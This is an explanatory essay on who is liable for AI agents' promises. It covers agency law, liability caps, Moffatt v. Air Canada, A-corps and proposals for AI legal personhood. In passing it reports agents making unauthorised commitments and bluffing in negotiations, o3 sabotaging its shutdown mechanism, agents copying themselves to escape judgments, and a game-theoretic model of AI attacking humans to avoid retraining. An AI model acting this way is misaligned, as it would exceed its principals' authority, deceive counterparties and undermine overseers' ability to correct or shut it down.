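A threat can also be dangerous because nobody can withdraw it. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to ensure nuclear retaliation even if an attack incapacitated its leaders. The system was meant to deter an attack, but a false alarm could have been catastrophic. Hammond and colleagues point out that some commitments are believable only if people cannot intervene, so whoever makes them has a reason to remove human control.

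Keeping a human in charge does not always help. In 2003, during the Iraq war, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. The operators had a minute to stop it, but they trusted the system.

Agreements between agents can also harm people who are not part of them. Duclaux and colleagues worry about cases where one AI system is supposed to check another, because the check fails if the two can make a binding deal to hide each other's faults. In such cases it may be safer to limit what the systems can learn about each other.

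Hammond and colleagues propose limiting the areas in which AI systems may make binding commitments and developing agents that can renegotiate when circumstances change. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest requiring extra approval or disclosure before some contracts can run in an Airlock.

Schelling's distinction between threats and promises suggests another safeguard, letting the recipient of any commitment cancel it. This would leave ordinary promises intact but make a pure threat useless, because the target would cancel it at once. It would not stop the ransomware, because the victim wants the criminal to be bound to unlock the files.

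## Whose money stands behind an AI agent's promise

Software that holds a deposit can pay out only that deposit. For anything more, the customer has to collect from the person or company using the agent, known as its principal. The principal's liability cap therefore applies to the agent's promises too, whether that cap comes from a company's limited liability or a person's right to a bankruptcy discharge. The same AI model can make a believable million-dollar promise for a bank, but the same promise is nearly worthless when made for a company with $50,000.

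### Who owes the money

An AI agent cannot owe anything, because current law treats AI as property with no rights or duties of its own (*Operational Agency*, 2026). Some agents now control digital wallets and can spend without asking anyone, but according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026), US law does not hold the agent responsible when something goes wrong.

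The basic American rule comes from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute that every state except New York has adopted, according to the law firm Proskauer's guide *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Massachusetts's version of the key provision, *Section 14*, lets two parties' "electronic agents" form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" the agents' actions. The drafters, writing in 1999, regarded such software as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results. They also foresaw programs that could learn and act autonomously, and left the courts to adapt the rule to them.

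The United Nations' trade law commission adopted a similar text, the *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, in July 2024. In the accompanying guide, UNCITRAL (2025) describes automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality of their own. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise in advance, a system's output counts as the act of the person who uses the system to produce it. To identify that person, a court might consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. If a shop rents a pricing agent from a software firm, the shop, not the software firm, would normally be bound by the agent's prices. The model law has no force until a country enacts it, and it settles only whose act the output was, leaving other law to determine what that person owes.

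A small Canadian case shows how a company might try to avoid this result. In November 2022, after Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt to buy a ticket at once if needed and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. This contradicted the airline's own web page, and the airline refused the refund. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had said. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", and rejected the argument because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

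The case supports the rule about contracts less strongly than its fame suggests. The chatbot had only answered a question, and the tribunal found that the airline had carelessly given false information, not that the chatbot had made a binding promise. But the tribunal did refuse to let the airline treat its chatbot as a separate party.

Legal scholars disagree about why an AI agent's promise binds its user. Deborah DeMott, who led the drafting of the standard American summary of agency law, regards an AI agent as an instrument, not a legal agent. Mik (2026) reports this view with approval in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, and *Governing AI Agents* (2025) calls it the apparent consensus. Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, would instead apply much of agency law to AI systems without making them legal persons. On either view, the customer sues the user. The difference matters mainly when the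 software does something its user never wanted.

Regulators seem to be moving the same way. The commentator Brinsa (2026) reports in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors. But *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes banks that have begun to block outside AI agents from customers' accounts, and links this to uncertainty about who counts as giving the agents' instructions.

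### A company with $50,000 and a promise of $1 million

Suppose a small trading company has $50,000 in assets and uses an AI agent to sell machine parts. With the company's authorisation, the agent promises a factory a part by 1 June and agrees that the company will cover the factory's losses, up to $1,000,000, if the part is late. The part arrives in July. The factory loses $1,000,000 as a result, so the rule against penalties does not block its claim, and a court awards the full sum.

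What the factory can collect from the company depends on who else is owed money:

| The company's other debts | What the factory collects |
|---|---|
| None | $50,000 |
| $200,000 to ordinary creditors | about $41,700 |
| $50,000 to a bank with first claim on all its assets | nothing |

With only $50,000 to lose, the company also has too little reason to be careful with such promises, which is Shavell's judgment-proof problem. A human salesperson could also promise more than the company can pay, but an AI agent can do so much faster because it can negotiate with many customers at once. Twenty factories might each check that the company has $50,000 and accept a guarantee for that amount. If one supplier's collapse delays all twenty parts, the factories have a total of $1,000,000 in claims and get $2,500 each.

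The factory's lawyers would next look at the owner, whom limited liability normally protects. The factory can still collect from the owner if the owner signed a personal guarantee or personally deceived it, for example by sending it false accounts. A court can also disregard the company and make the owner pay the company's debts, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman 2026) describes this as a remedy against owners who use a company to commit fraud or injustice. American judges typically ask whether the owner used the company's money as their own, kept proper records, and started the business with a realistic amount of money.

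An owner who has run the parts company honestly for five years would probably not be held personally liable, even though $50,000 was far too little to back the guarantee. Courts rarely hold an owner liable only because the company had too little money, and a judge may point out that the factory could have asked for a personal guarantee before it signed. An owner who sets up five companies with $1,000 each, has agents sell guarantees through all of them and moves the fees to a private account is much more likely to be held liable. Even if the court treats the five companies as separate from their owner, it may order the owner to return the fees.

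Insurance might help, but many liability policies cover injuries and damaged property, not late delivery. Suppose the company has a $500,000 policy for mistakes made by its software. The factory might get up to $500,000 more if the agent had sent the part to the wrong city, but the insurer would probably pay nothing if the company had merely run out of stock. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), insurers, courts and regulators are leaving businesses to pay for answers their chatbots invent, so an ordinary policy may not cover a company's agent.

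That leaves the AI's developer, which may be worth billions but has no contract with the factory. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) sets out the argument for making AI providers strictly liable for failures, as manufacturers can be for defective products. Users often cannot find or fix defects in an agent, so the provider may be able to prevent failures more cheaply. But product liability mainly compensates people for injuries and damaged property, so a factory that has lost only profits would usually struggle to use it.

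The parts company does have a contract with the developer and may be able to sue if the agent was faulty. UNCITRAL's text does not affect such claims. But if the contract limits them to a year's fees of $6,000, winning adds at most $6,000 to what the creditors share. Even when an agent runs on a famous company's model, that company has usually promised the customer nothing.

All this assumes that the factory knows whom to sue. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a household that lets an AI agent improve its internet connection. The agent makes copies of itself and consults other firms' agents, and together they route the connection through a defence contractor's network. When investigators arrive, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the route. Arbel and colleagues argue that the law needs a way to tie every AI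 action to a human principal. Without one, p, the chance of enforcement, may be close to zero no matter how rich the principal is.

### Promises the principal never approved

If the company had told its agent never to guarantee more than $10,000, it might deny that it owed the factory the $1,000,000 at all. In the condition for a believable promise, limited liability restricts W, the reachable assets, whereas a lack of authority can reduce D, the damages a court would award, to zero, however wealthy the company is.

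Agency law gives the customer some protection. An agent has actual authority to do what the principal has allowed, and apparent authority to do what the principal has led others to reasonably believe it may do. If the company's website says that its agent can agree to all terms of sale, the company may still be bound when the agent exceeds a secret limit of $10,000. The factory's case is weaker if it knew of the limit, or if a guarantee twenty times the size of the company should have made it suspicious.

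If a salesperson claims authority they do not have, the customer can usually sue the salesperson personally. An AI agent cannot be sued, so a customer who fails to hold the principal to the agent's promise may have nobody left to sue.

Gervais and Nay argue that principals who give an agent a broad task, such as getting the best available terms, should bear the risk of what the agent agrees to. They ran 100 simulated negotiations in which one AI agent sold a software licence to another. Every session ended in agreement. The agents added terms that were not in their instructions and bluffed, for example by inventing budget limits. The experiment covers only one kind of deal, but it shows how a company could end up with terms no employee had thought of. Under agency law, a principal can also be liable for an agent's false statements, so a bluff may cost the company money.

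Some lawyers are less sure that broad instructions bind the user. *Agentic commerce*, an article by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, quotes the legal scholar Lauren Scholz's view that vague instructions may not show enough intention to support a promise. Taken far, this view would reward carelessness, because a company could more easily escape its agent's bad bargains by telling the agent less. Gervais and Nay's argument is stronger where the company chose to let the agent negotiate and the customer had no reason to doubt it.

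UNCITRAL's text also holds users to surprising results in most cases. It includes an exception that countries can choose to adopt, under which the customer cannot rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the customer knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. Under that exception, a buyer probably could not insist on the sale if a dealer's agent offered a $20,000 car for $1, but the dealer would probably have to honor an offer of $17,000.

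Companies can settle more of this by contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers clauses drafted for the European Law Institute, which has not yet approved them. The parties can list which AI systems each may use and define in advance what counts as an "unexpected outcome". One version of the definition compares the system's action with limits written into the contract, and another compares it with what the parties could reasonably expect. A further option requires a company that uses an unlisted system to compensate the other side for any resulting loss. These clauses suit firms that trade with each other regularly but do little for a customer who deals with an agent once.

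### Favours that no employee had authorised

*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) provides some evidence of how readily agents commit people to things they have not approved. In a simulated company, four employees let their personal AI agents decide who does which task. Alice and Carol are both data scientists, and one of them has to work with Bob. Both have told colleagues in private messages that they want to avoid him because of harassment. Their agents can read these messages but have been told not to reveal their contents. The employees tell the agents to handle the matter without waiting for approval, and another agent keeps pressing for reasons.

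The researchers ran this ten times with each of nine AI models, for a total of 90 runs. Each run included Alice's agent and Carol's agent. Of these 180 agents, 31 (17%) offered the other employee a favour in their own employee's name, such as reviewing her work or taking over a project. Neither employee had authorised any of these offers. In one run, Carol's agent promised Alice access to meetings that Carol did not attend.

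Claude Opus 5 made such offers in 11 of 20 cases and Qwen3.8-Flash in 9 of 20, while GPT-5.6 Sol made none. The other six models together made 11 such offers in 120 cases.

Taraz and colleagues built one scenario to create a conflict and removed the easy ways out, and the two agents in each run influenced each other, so the 17% doesn't estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary work. The offers also achieved very little. The other agent mentioned a favour among its reasons for agreeing to work with Bob in only one run. Few of the offers were conditional on getting something back, so most look more like friendly gestures than contracts a court would enforce. The experiment does show that an agent may commit its user's time without anyone telling it to. An instruction to handle something without waiting for approval is also close to the kind of broad task that Gervais and Nay think puts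 the risk on the principal.

Restricting what the agent can do is more reliable than telling it what it may promise. Desai and Riedl (2026) point out in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that agents usually act through interfaces that accept only certain requests. If the parts company's ordering system rejects any guarantee above $10,000, the agent cannot enter one, though it might still mention a larger figure in a chat. The Airlock described earlier also lets the customer check the limit. If the customer can see that the agent can complete only contracts the company has approved, they no longer have to worry about whether the agent has authority, only about whether the company can pay.

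A principal may also keep a promise that it could dispute. Desai and Riedl mention a business owner who honoured the wrong prices his AI tools had quoted to customers, and who kept testing the software to prevent more errors. Reputation can give a company a reason to do this for a few cheap orders, but the parts company could not afford to honour a $1,000,000 mistake.

### The slave's fund in Roman law

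Roman law dealt with a similar combination of limited funds and limited authority. Enslaved people had no legal personality, yet some ran businesses for their masters. A master could give a slave a *peculium*, a fund that the slave managed but the master legally owned. *Operational Agency* explains that a creditor could sue the master for the whole debt if the slave had acted on the master's direct orders, but only up to the fund's value if the deal was simply part of managing the fund.

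Suppose a slave who managed a fund of 500 coins bought cloth on credit for 800. If the master had ordered the purchase, the cloth merchant could claim 800. If the slave had decided on it himself as part of the business, the merchant could claim at most 500. A merchant therefore needed to know how much was in the fund and whether the master had ordered the purchase. Another Roman rule made a master fully liable for the business of a shop he had put a slave in charge of.

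Chesterman names Andrew Katz and Ugo Pagallo among the writers who have seen a model for AI here, and remarks that they are drawing on "the darker history of slavery". The comparison also has a practical weakness. A slave could often hope to buy freedom with money from the fund, which gave him a personal reason to protect it that an AI agent does not have.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) proposes a "digital peculium", registered capital or insurance that an AI agent would have to hold to cover damage it might cause, much as money in escrow covers a particular deal. The paper also warns that an agent banned for misconduct could copy itself and return under a new identity, as some owners close an indebted company and open another. A compulsory fund would make this more expensive, because each new identity would need new capital or insurance.

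Such a fund could set either a minimum or a maximum on the money available to pay a claim. Suppose a company with $10 million puts $200,000 behind its agent, and a customer loses $1 million. If the fund is only a minimum, the customer gets $200,000 quickly and can sue the company for the other $800,000. If the fund also caps the company's liability, as the Roman fund often capped the master's, the customer gets only $200,000. That would leave the customer worse off than under present law, which makes the whole $10 million available.

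A company can already create something close to the capped version by running the agent through a subsidiary with $200,000. Customers who know this can insist on a guarantee from the parent or pay less. Strangers whom the agent harms can do neither. An earlier version of Desai and Riedl's article, *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025), warns that the more independence the law attributes to software, the more companies will try to limit their liability for it. Chesterman would require financial security for possible harm and keep any limit on liability transparent. The minimum version of the fund fits that advice better than the capped version and does not need a new kind of legal person.

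### When the promise is worth more than the principal's liability

Money set aside in advance can make an agent's promise worth far more than a claim against its principal. Suppose the parts company goes bankrupt with $50,000 in assets and $1,000,000 in debts, of which it owes one customer $40,000. As an ordinary creditor, that customer gets 5 cents on the dollar, or $2,000. If the agent had put $40,000 in escrow when it made the deal, the customer would normally get all of it. The other creditors would then share $10,000 and get about 1 cent on the dollar. (Timing matters, because a court may undo a deposit that a failing company makes to favour an old creditor.)

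An agent can make a believable promise for more than its principal owns if someone richer guarantees it. A bank could guarantee the parts company's deliveries up to $1,000,000, and so could the AI's developer if it wanted to reassure its clients' customers.

A prohibition that software enforces, such as the Airlock's ban on sending the family's passport elsewhere, needs no money behind it at all.

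The factory wants compensation, but the most the parts company's agent can prove on its own is that it has set aside the company's entire $50,000 for this contract. That is better for the factory than a claim it might have to share with nineteen others. But $950,000 of the promised cover still has no money behind it, and checking the agent's code won't change that.

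## Proposals to let AI agents be sued in their own name

The parts company's AI agent could offer the factory more if it had its own money and a court could take that money when the agent broke a promise. Under present law, an AI system cannot own anything or be a defendant. Several legal scholars want to change this. Salib and Goldstein make the most ambitious case, mainly as a way to prevent a violent conflict between people and AI.

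### How ordinary contracts might prevent a conflict

Salib and Goldstein write about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI systems that outperform people at most valuable work and can carry out long plans on their own. They expect such a system's goals to differ at least partly from its owner's. The owner would then want to switch it off or retrain it, and the system would resist, because afterwards it could no longer pursue its goals. In their model, each side can attack the other or leave it alone. The first number in each cell is the AI's payoff and the second is humanity's:

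| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 instead of 3,000. The numbers are only illustrative.

Threatening the AI with penalties would not help, because a system that already expects its owner to delete it has almost nothing left to lose, much like a contractor with too little money to pay a court judgment.

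A right not to be deleted might help, but whatever the AI gained from it would come out of the humans' share. Suppose the law made humans leave the AI 1,500 of the 5,000 they get from a one-sided attack. The AI would then rather submit (1,500) than fight (1,000), and humans would rather exploit it (3,500) than leave it alone (3,000). But if a one-sided attack were worth only 3,999, no transfer could meet both conditions, because the AI would need more than 1,000 to submit, which would leave humans with less than 3,000. The AI would also have reason to fear that humans would later take the right away.

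Both sides gain from a contract, so each has a reason to keep making them. An AI might, for example, design a vaccine in exchange for computing time. Salib and Goldstein value each such trade at 3 to each side, as in their goods game with a court. A successful attack is worth 5,000 to the attacker but ends the game, while trade can continue. After 1,667 trades each side has 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking. Salib and Goldstein concede that a court could not enforce a single promise never to fight, but it could enforce each of these small deals.

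The right to make contracts would be worth little to an AI if its owner could take whatever it earned, or threaten to delete it unless it accepted worse terms. Salib and Goldstein would therefore also let AI systems own property and sue anyone who harms them. They cite Portugal around 1600, when the Inquisition could jail a merchant and confiscate everything he owned. Foreigners who had given him credit could not collect, so they became reluctant to deal with Portuguese traders. Creditors would have the same reason to avoid an AI whose owner could empty its account at any moment.

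An AI with property and contracts would also have something to lose. A court could fine it, or a regulator could bar it from certain kinds of business, with penalties in proportion to the offence. For some offences, Salib and Goldstein would base the penalty on how much the offence helped the AI escape human control, rather than on the harm done, which is how courts usually set damages. An AI that secretly improved its own abilities, for example, might not have hurt anyone yet.

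### What the repeated game leaves out

The figure of 1,667 trades is right only if a gain in ten years is worth as much as a gain today. Slight impatience just raises the number of trades needed, which Salib and Goldstein say is generally the effect of impatience, but with greater impatience no number of trades is enough. If each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, less than the 5,000 from attacking. Trade can be worth more than attacking only if the value falls by less than 0.06% a round, which is about 3% a year with one trade a week and about 20% a year with one a day. A constant risk that trade will break down has the same effect as impatience.

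Trade also deters an attack only if more of it is still to come. In the model, a side that attacks ends up with 5,000 in total, even if it has already earned thousands by trading. A real attacker would probably keep its earlier gains, so it would compare the 5,000 with what it could still earn from trade. If both sides knew which trade would be the last, each would want to attack before it. Expecting this, each would want to attack one round earlier, and so on back to the start. Salib and Goldstein accept that cooperation depends on the game having no known end. Trust similarly collapsed in the last round of Bohnet and colleagues' experiment.

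A side that is sure the other will attack does better by attacking (1,000) than by waiting (0), even if peaceful trade is worth more than 5,000. Peace therefore depends on what each side expects the other to do. If the trade is worth 6,000 in total, trading is better only when the chance of an attack is below 50%. If it is worth 5,100, the chance must be below about 9%. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting rights early, while AI systems are still weak. Humans would then be giving up something they could have kept, which might convince later, stronger systems that humans mean to cooperate.

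People also need something to sell. Salib and Goldstein describe a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She still saves $200 by paying an accountant $300, because her half hour is worth $500. An AI that was better than people at everything might likewise pay them to maintain its computers, if it had more valuable uses for its computing power. But people need energy to live. If the AI were short of energy, it would gain more by taking theirs than by hiring them, and the case for peace through trade would fail.

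Evidence from human conflicts gives the argument some support. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But none of these groups could copy themselves or suddenly become much more capable than their neighbours.

An AI could also use its property to become strong enough to win a conflict with few losses, and it would then have little reason to keep trading. To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein would bar AI systems from buying weapons or improving themselves without human oversight. They think the remaining risk is worth taking because, in their model, dangerous systems without rights are almost certain to attack. Much of their case depends on that assumption. If developers can control capable systems in other ways,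 granting rights adds the risk of AI systems building up power and does little to reduce the risk of attack.

### Why liability needs a stable target

A creditor who sues a person can expect the same person to be there when the case ends. An AI agent can copy itself, divide a job among the copies and stop running when the job is done. Suppose the law simply made agents liable for their own promises, and an agent with $10,000 caused a customer to lose $50,000. Before the trial, the agent could start a copy, send it the $10,000 and shut down, leaving the customer to win a judgment against a program that no longer existed.

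Arbel and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either of them does wrong, people blame Anna. If Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If the twins are happy as long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna will confess to everything and give her own savings to Betty. To deter them, the law has to treat the twins as two people in the first case and as one in the second.

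For AI agents, this means a penalty has to fall on all the programs that share a goal, and only on them. Nobody can reliably identify such a group from outside. Two copies of one model may have different instructions and compete with each other, while programs from different companies may be working together.

### A company run by AI

Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that people own and AI systems manage. It would hold property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. The law would require the owners to disclose who they are.

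The owner would first give an AI manager a secret digital key, which works like a signature. The manager could then issue limited passes to other programs. One pass might let a program read a home network's settings but not change them, and another might let a program spend up to $100. A public registry would hold the information needed to check these credentials, so a bank or supplier could confirm in well under a second that a signature was genuine and that the pass covered the deal.

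This would largely settle disputes about authority. If the parts company had capped its agent's guarantees at $10,000, the factory's computer would have rejected the $1,000,000 guarantee before anyone relied on it. The A-corp also could not disown a contract signed with its key by blaming a disobedient program, because the law would not treat the program as a separate party.

The A-corp would keep its money no matter which programs ran it. An agent that owed $50,000 could not escape the debt by shutting down, because the creditor would sue the A-corp. If a copy of the agent left the A-corp, it would have no money unless the manager gave it some, and a court could reverse a transfer made to avoid a debt. Sellers of computing power might also avoid the copy, because they could not sue it if it failed to pay.

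Arbel and colleagues think this arrangement would create a stable target for lawsuits without anyone having to work out which programs share a goal. A manager that gave its key to a program with different aims could lose everything the company owned, so it would share control only with programs it trusted. A-corps whose managers chose badly would run out of money and computing power. They predict that each surviving A-corp would tend to behave like a single agent with consistent goals, though no A-corps exist yet.

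Some of the legal groundwork already exists. Wyoming and Tennessee let people register organisations that make decisions through software, although Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be human. Most of the technology is also familiar, since web browsers already use digital certificates to check that a website is genuine.

The owners of an A-corp would normally have limited liability, though a court could still pierce the corporate veil if they had committed fraud or put in far too little money. Arbel and colleagues defend the limit partly as a way to persuade people to use A-corps, but they are willing to make owners pay more if experience shows that they should. Customers would face the same problem as with a subsidiary that has little money, because they could normally collect only what the owners had put into the A-corp. They could therefore recover less by suing the agent than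 they would under present law.

Arbel and colleagues want the law eventually to require AI agents that act in public to do so through a registered A-corp, partly because some people they harm, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car, never chose to deal with them. Businesses would have to check agents' credentials, as banks must check their customers' identities. Registration would let the pedestrian identify whom to sue, but it would not ensure that the company had money to pay damages. The law would therefore also need to require a minimum fund or insurance, like the "digital peculium" described earlier.

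### Suing a ship

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* draws on maritime law to deal with AI agents that have no known owner. A ship can do great damage in a foreign port while its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so courts let a claimant sue the ship itself. They can hold it in port and, if nobody pays the claim, sell it. The paper's example is an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its servers and keeps running for years after its owner has died. If it harmed someone, a court could seize its money or "arrest" its software. The paper treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that the law can assign separately, so an agent could have a duty to pay damages without a right to vote.

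The comparison with ships is a weaker argument for AI personhood than it seems. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) explains that these lawsuits let a court deal with property when its owner is absent or unknown, without making the ship a person. In an 1828 American case, the named defendant was 422 casks of wine, and the court did not hold the casks responsible for anything. Legislators could likewise let courts seize an ownerless agent's funds without giving the agent any legal status. Alexander and colleagues do not oppose AI personhood in general, and they expect the law to become incoherent if it treats every future AI system as an object.

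A ship is also much easier to seize than an AI agent, because it is in only one place, and it is valuable. An agent's software may be worth nothing to a buyer, and seizing one copy leaves the others running. The claimant would mostly depend on the agent's money, which a court can reach easily only if a bank or other company in its jurisdiction holds it.

### Would an AI agent mind losing money?

A lawsuit can compensate a customer even if the agent does not care about losing, but it deters the agent only if the prospect of losing changes what the agent does. Sceptics doubt that it would, since an AI may feel no fear of poverty and no shame at losing a case.

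Arbel and colleagues reply that deterrence does not require feelings. An agent that manages a warehouse needs money to restock it and computing power to keep running. If it would lose both by breaking a contract, an agent that is good at its job will take that into account. The researchers have built an online simulation in which language models change their behaviour as the legal penalties change.

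A model that responds to a penalty described in its instructions may still overlook one that nobody has mentioned. The length of an agent's task also matters, because an agent that a company uses for one afternoon has no use for the company's money when the case comes to court two years later.

It is also unclear what an agent would treat as its own loss. In tests by Palisade Research in 2025, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the mechanism for shutting it down in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the researchers told them that no other copy existed. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models give weight to the survival of their copies. If so, emptying one copy's account might do little to deter an agent that had well-funded copies elsewhere, unless all the copies belonged to the same A-corp.

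Arbel and colleagues expect an A-corp whose manager ignores the threat of a lawsuit to lose its money and disappear. This would remove careless companies over time, but each failure could leave customers and bystanders with losses that nobody pays for.

### The case for leaving liability with people

Chesterman argues that most countries could make AI systems legal persons, but that none should for now. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider treating the most advanced robots as "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. If a self-driving car had that status, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car. Winning the suit would be "an empty formality" if the car owned nothing. Chesterman calls this "responsibility without retribution" and warns that companies could use it to shift blame onto machines they had built.

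An A-corp avoids part of this problem because it has human owners and can hold assets. But any money a court takes from it reduces the value of the owners' stake, so people still pay for the agent's mistakes, up to a limit. Chesterman would allow companies designed for AI systems if the limit on liability were transparent and the usual rules for companies applied. His practical disagreement with Arbel and colleagues is therefore smaller than the argument about personhood suggests, and is mostly about whether such a company is necessary. Chesterman thinks stronger versions of existing rules would be enough for now.

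Desai and Riedl also want responsibility to stay with the people and companies that use AI agents. Arbel and colleagues respond with the example of a Wal-Mart employee who commits murder. Punishing only Wal-Mart would be absurd, because its managers cannot watch every employee constantly, while the employee can prevent the murder by not committing it. Similarly, a user who had to check every decision their AI agent made would lose most of the benefit of having one. Arbel and colleagues conclude that making the user pay does not deter the harm if the user could not practicably have prevented it.

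That conclusion is too strong. A company that has to pay for all the harm its agents do has a reason to buy safer agents, limit what they can sign and keep them away from the riskiest jobs, even if it cannot foresee a particular mistake. The comparison with the employee is also imperfect, because an employee who loses a lawsuit pays with their own money, while an A-corp pays with its owners' money. Arbel and colleagues have a stronger argument when the user is abroad, dead or judgment-proof. Even then, suing the A-corp helps the victim only if someone put enough money into it beforehand.

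Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI. Salib and Goldstein's proposal would conflict with both laws, but an A-corp might not, because the legal person would be a company with human owners. In 2025 an Ohio legislator introduced a bill that would also stop AI systems from owning property or managing companies, which would rule out the A-corp too.

### Promises made to AI systems

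Because AI systems cannot sue, people have trouble making believable promises to them. Suppose a developer suspects that one of its models is hiding a dangerous flaw and offers to spend $1 million on a cause the model favours if it reveals the flaw. Once the developer has the information, it gains by keeping the money. Salib and Goldstein point out that an owner can break such a promise at will. The model can rely only on the developer's reputation and good faith, so it has little reason to accept the offer, and the developer never learns about the flaw. The developer has assets and other people can sue it, but it cannot give the model the power to do so.

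Developers have begun to make commitments about how they will treat their models. Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, partly because models that try to avoid shutdown could be dangerous. No model could sue Anthropic for breaking this commitment. Arbel and colleagues add that the commitment can make a model more willing to accept shutdown only if the saved weights preserve that model's goals. If the goals come from a particular conversation or set of memories, keeping only the weights may not be enough.

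Some AI safety researchers have proposed a way to make such promises enforceable without changing the law. The developer would contract with people the model has reason to trust, such as the trustees of a charity. It would promise to pay them $1 million once the model had revealed the flaw, and they would agree to spend the money on a cause the model chose. If the developer refused to pay, the trustees could sue. A ban on AI personhood would not obviously prevent this, because every party to the contract would be a person or organisation that can already go to court.

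If the contract required the developer only to treat the model well, the trustees might win a case and recover almost nothing, because they had lost nothing themselves. A fixed payment owed to the trustees is easier to enforce. The developer could also put the money in escrow at the start, which would protect the payment if the developer later went bankrupt.

Schelling's house buyer shows a weakness in this plan. The buyer's bet was useful only if the third party would not agree to cancel it. Similarly, the developer might persuade the trustees to release it from its promise, and the model could not sue them for doing so. The contract could reduce this risk by requiring several independent trustees to approve any change, or by giving another charity the right to sue if the trustees failed to act.

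A model would also need to know that the contract was real. A person can check by hiring a lawyer or telephoning the charity, but the developer may control everything the model reads and may have shown it invented offers in earlier tests. Public contracts and a record of honest dealing with previous models could help. If the developer had deceived previous models about similar offers, later models might learn of it from their training data, and a public contract would then be weaker evidence that an offer was real.

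## Whether liability caps put humans at a disadvantage against AI agents

A company can already put a large deposit behind its AI agents' promises. A self-employed person usually has much less to offer, and has legal protections that they cannot sign away. This suggests an argument that people will lose out:

1. Believable promises win business.
2. The law caps what people can pledge.
3. AI agents face no such cap.
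4. People cannot close the gap by other means.
5. People will therefore lose ground to AI agents over time.

The first premise leaves out price. A customer may still accept the less trusted of two promises if it is cheap enough. A person loses the job because of the liability cap only if the customer wants a bigger discount than that person can afford to give.

### A tender that the capped bidder wins

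Suppose a hospital wants to move its records to a new system. The job takes six months and costs any bidder $200,000 in labour and equipment. Each bidder has a 10% chance of making a mistake that costs the hospital $500,000. One bidder is a self-employed programmer with $60,000 in reachable assets. The other is a company run by AI agents. It deposits $500,000 where the hospital can collect it, and tying up that money for six months at 8% a year costs the company $20,000.

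The hospital knows all this, can enforce any claim, and cares only about its average cost. If the programmer makes the mistake, the hospital bears $440,000 of the loss. The chance of that is 10%, so the hospital will hire the programmer only if the programmer's price is at least $44,000 below the company's.

| | Programmer | AI-run company |
|---|---|---|
| Discount for the uncovered loss | $44,000 | $0 |
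| Expected payment to the hospital | $6,000 | $50,000 |
| Cost of tying up the deposit | $0 | $20,000 |
| Total | $50,000 | $70,000 |

The company has to charge $270,000 to break even. The programmer breaks even at $206,000 and wins with any price below $226,000.

A liability cap therefore doesn't in itself put the programmer at a disadvantage, as long as the customer can put a price on it. Each bidder bears an expected loss of $50,000, but the programmer bears most of it by charging less rather than by paying damages. The company has the extra expense of a deposit. If the hospital trusted the company to pay without one, the two bidders would tie.

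### What brings the disadvantage back

In the tender example, both bidders are equally careful. Suppose instead that the risk is 20% without testing, and that $15,000 worth of testing keeps it at 10%. The company tests because doing so saves it $50,000 in expected damages, but the programmer would save only $6,000 and so doesn't test. The hospital foresees this and asks the programmer for a discount of $88,000. That raises the programmer's total to $100,000, while testing raises the company's to $85,000, so the company wins.

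This is Shavell's judgment-proof problem, and here it hurts the programmer as well as the hospital. If the hospital can watch the tests and make payment depend on them, the programmer's total falls to $65,000, which is low enough to win.

The hospital may also be unable to tell a good programmer from a bad one. Suppose half of all programmers have a 2% chance of making the mistake and half have an 18% chance. The hospital assumes the average, 10%, and asks every programmer for a $44,000 discount. A careful programmer also expects to pay $1,200 in damages, for a total of $45,200. An equally careful AI-run company expects to pay $10,000 in damages and $20,000 for its deposit. Its total is $30,000, so it wins. The deposit covers the whole loss, so the hospital doesn't need to know how careful the company is. If the hospital had known the careful programmer's true risk, the programmer's total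 would have been only $10,000.

If careful programmers then stop bidding, the hospital will expect an 18% risk from those who remain and ask for a discount of $79,200.

A customer who could not survive a large loss will want a bigger discount than the average loss justifies. In the original tender, the programmer can offer a discount of up to $64,000 before the company becomes cheaper. A small clinic that would have to close if it lost $440,000 might want a larger discount.

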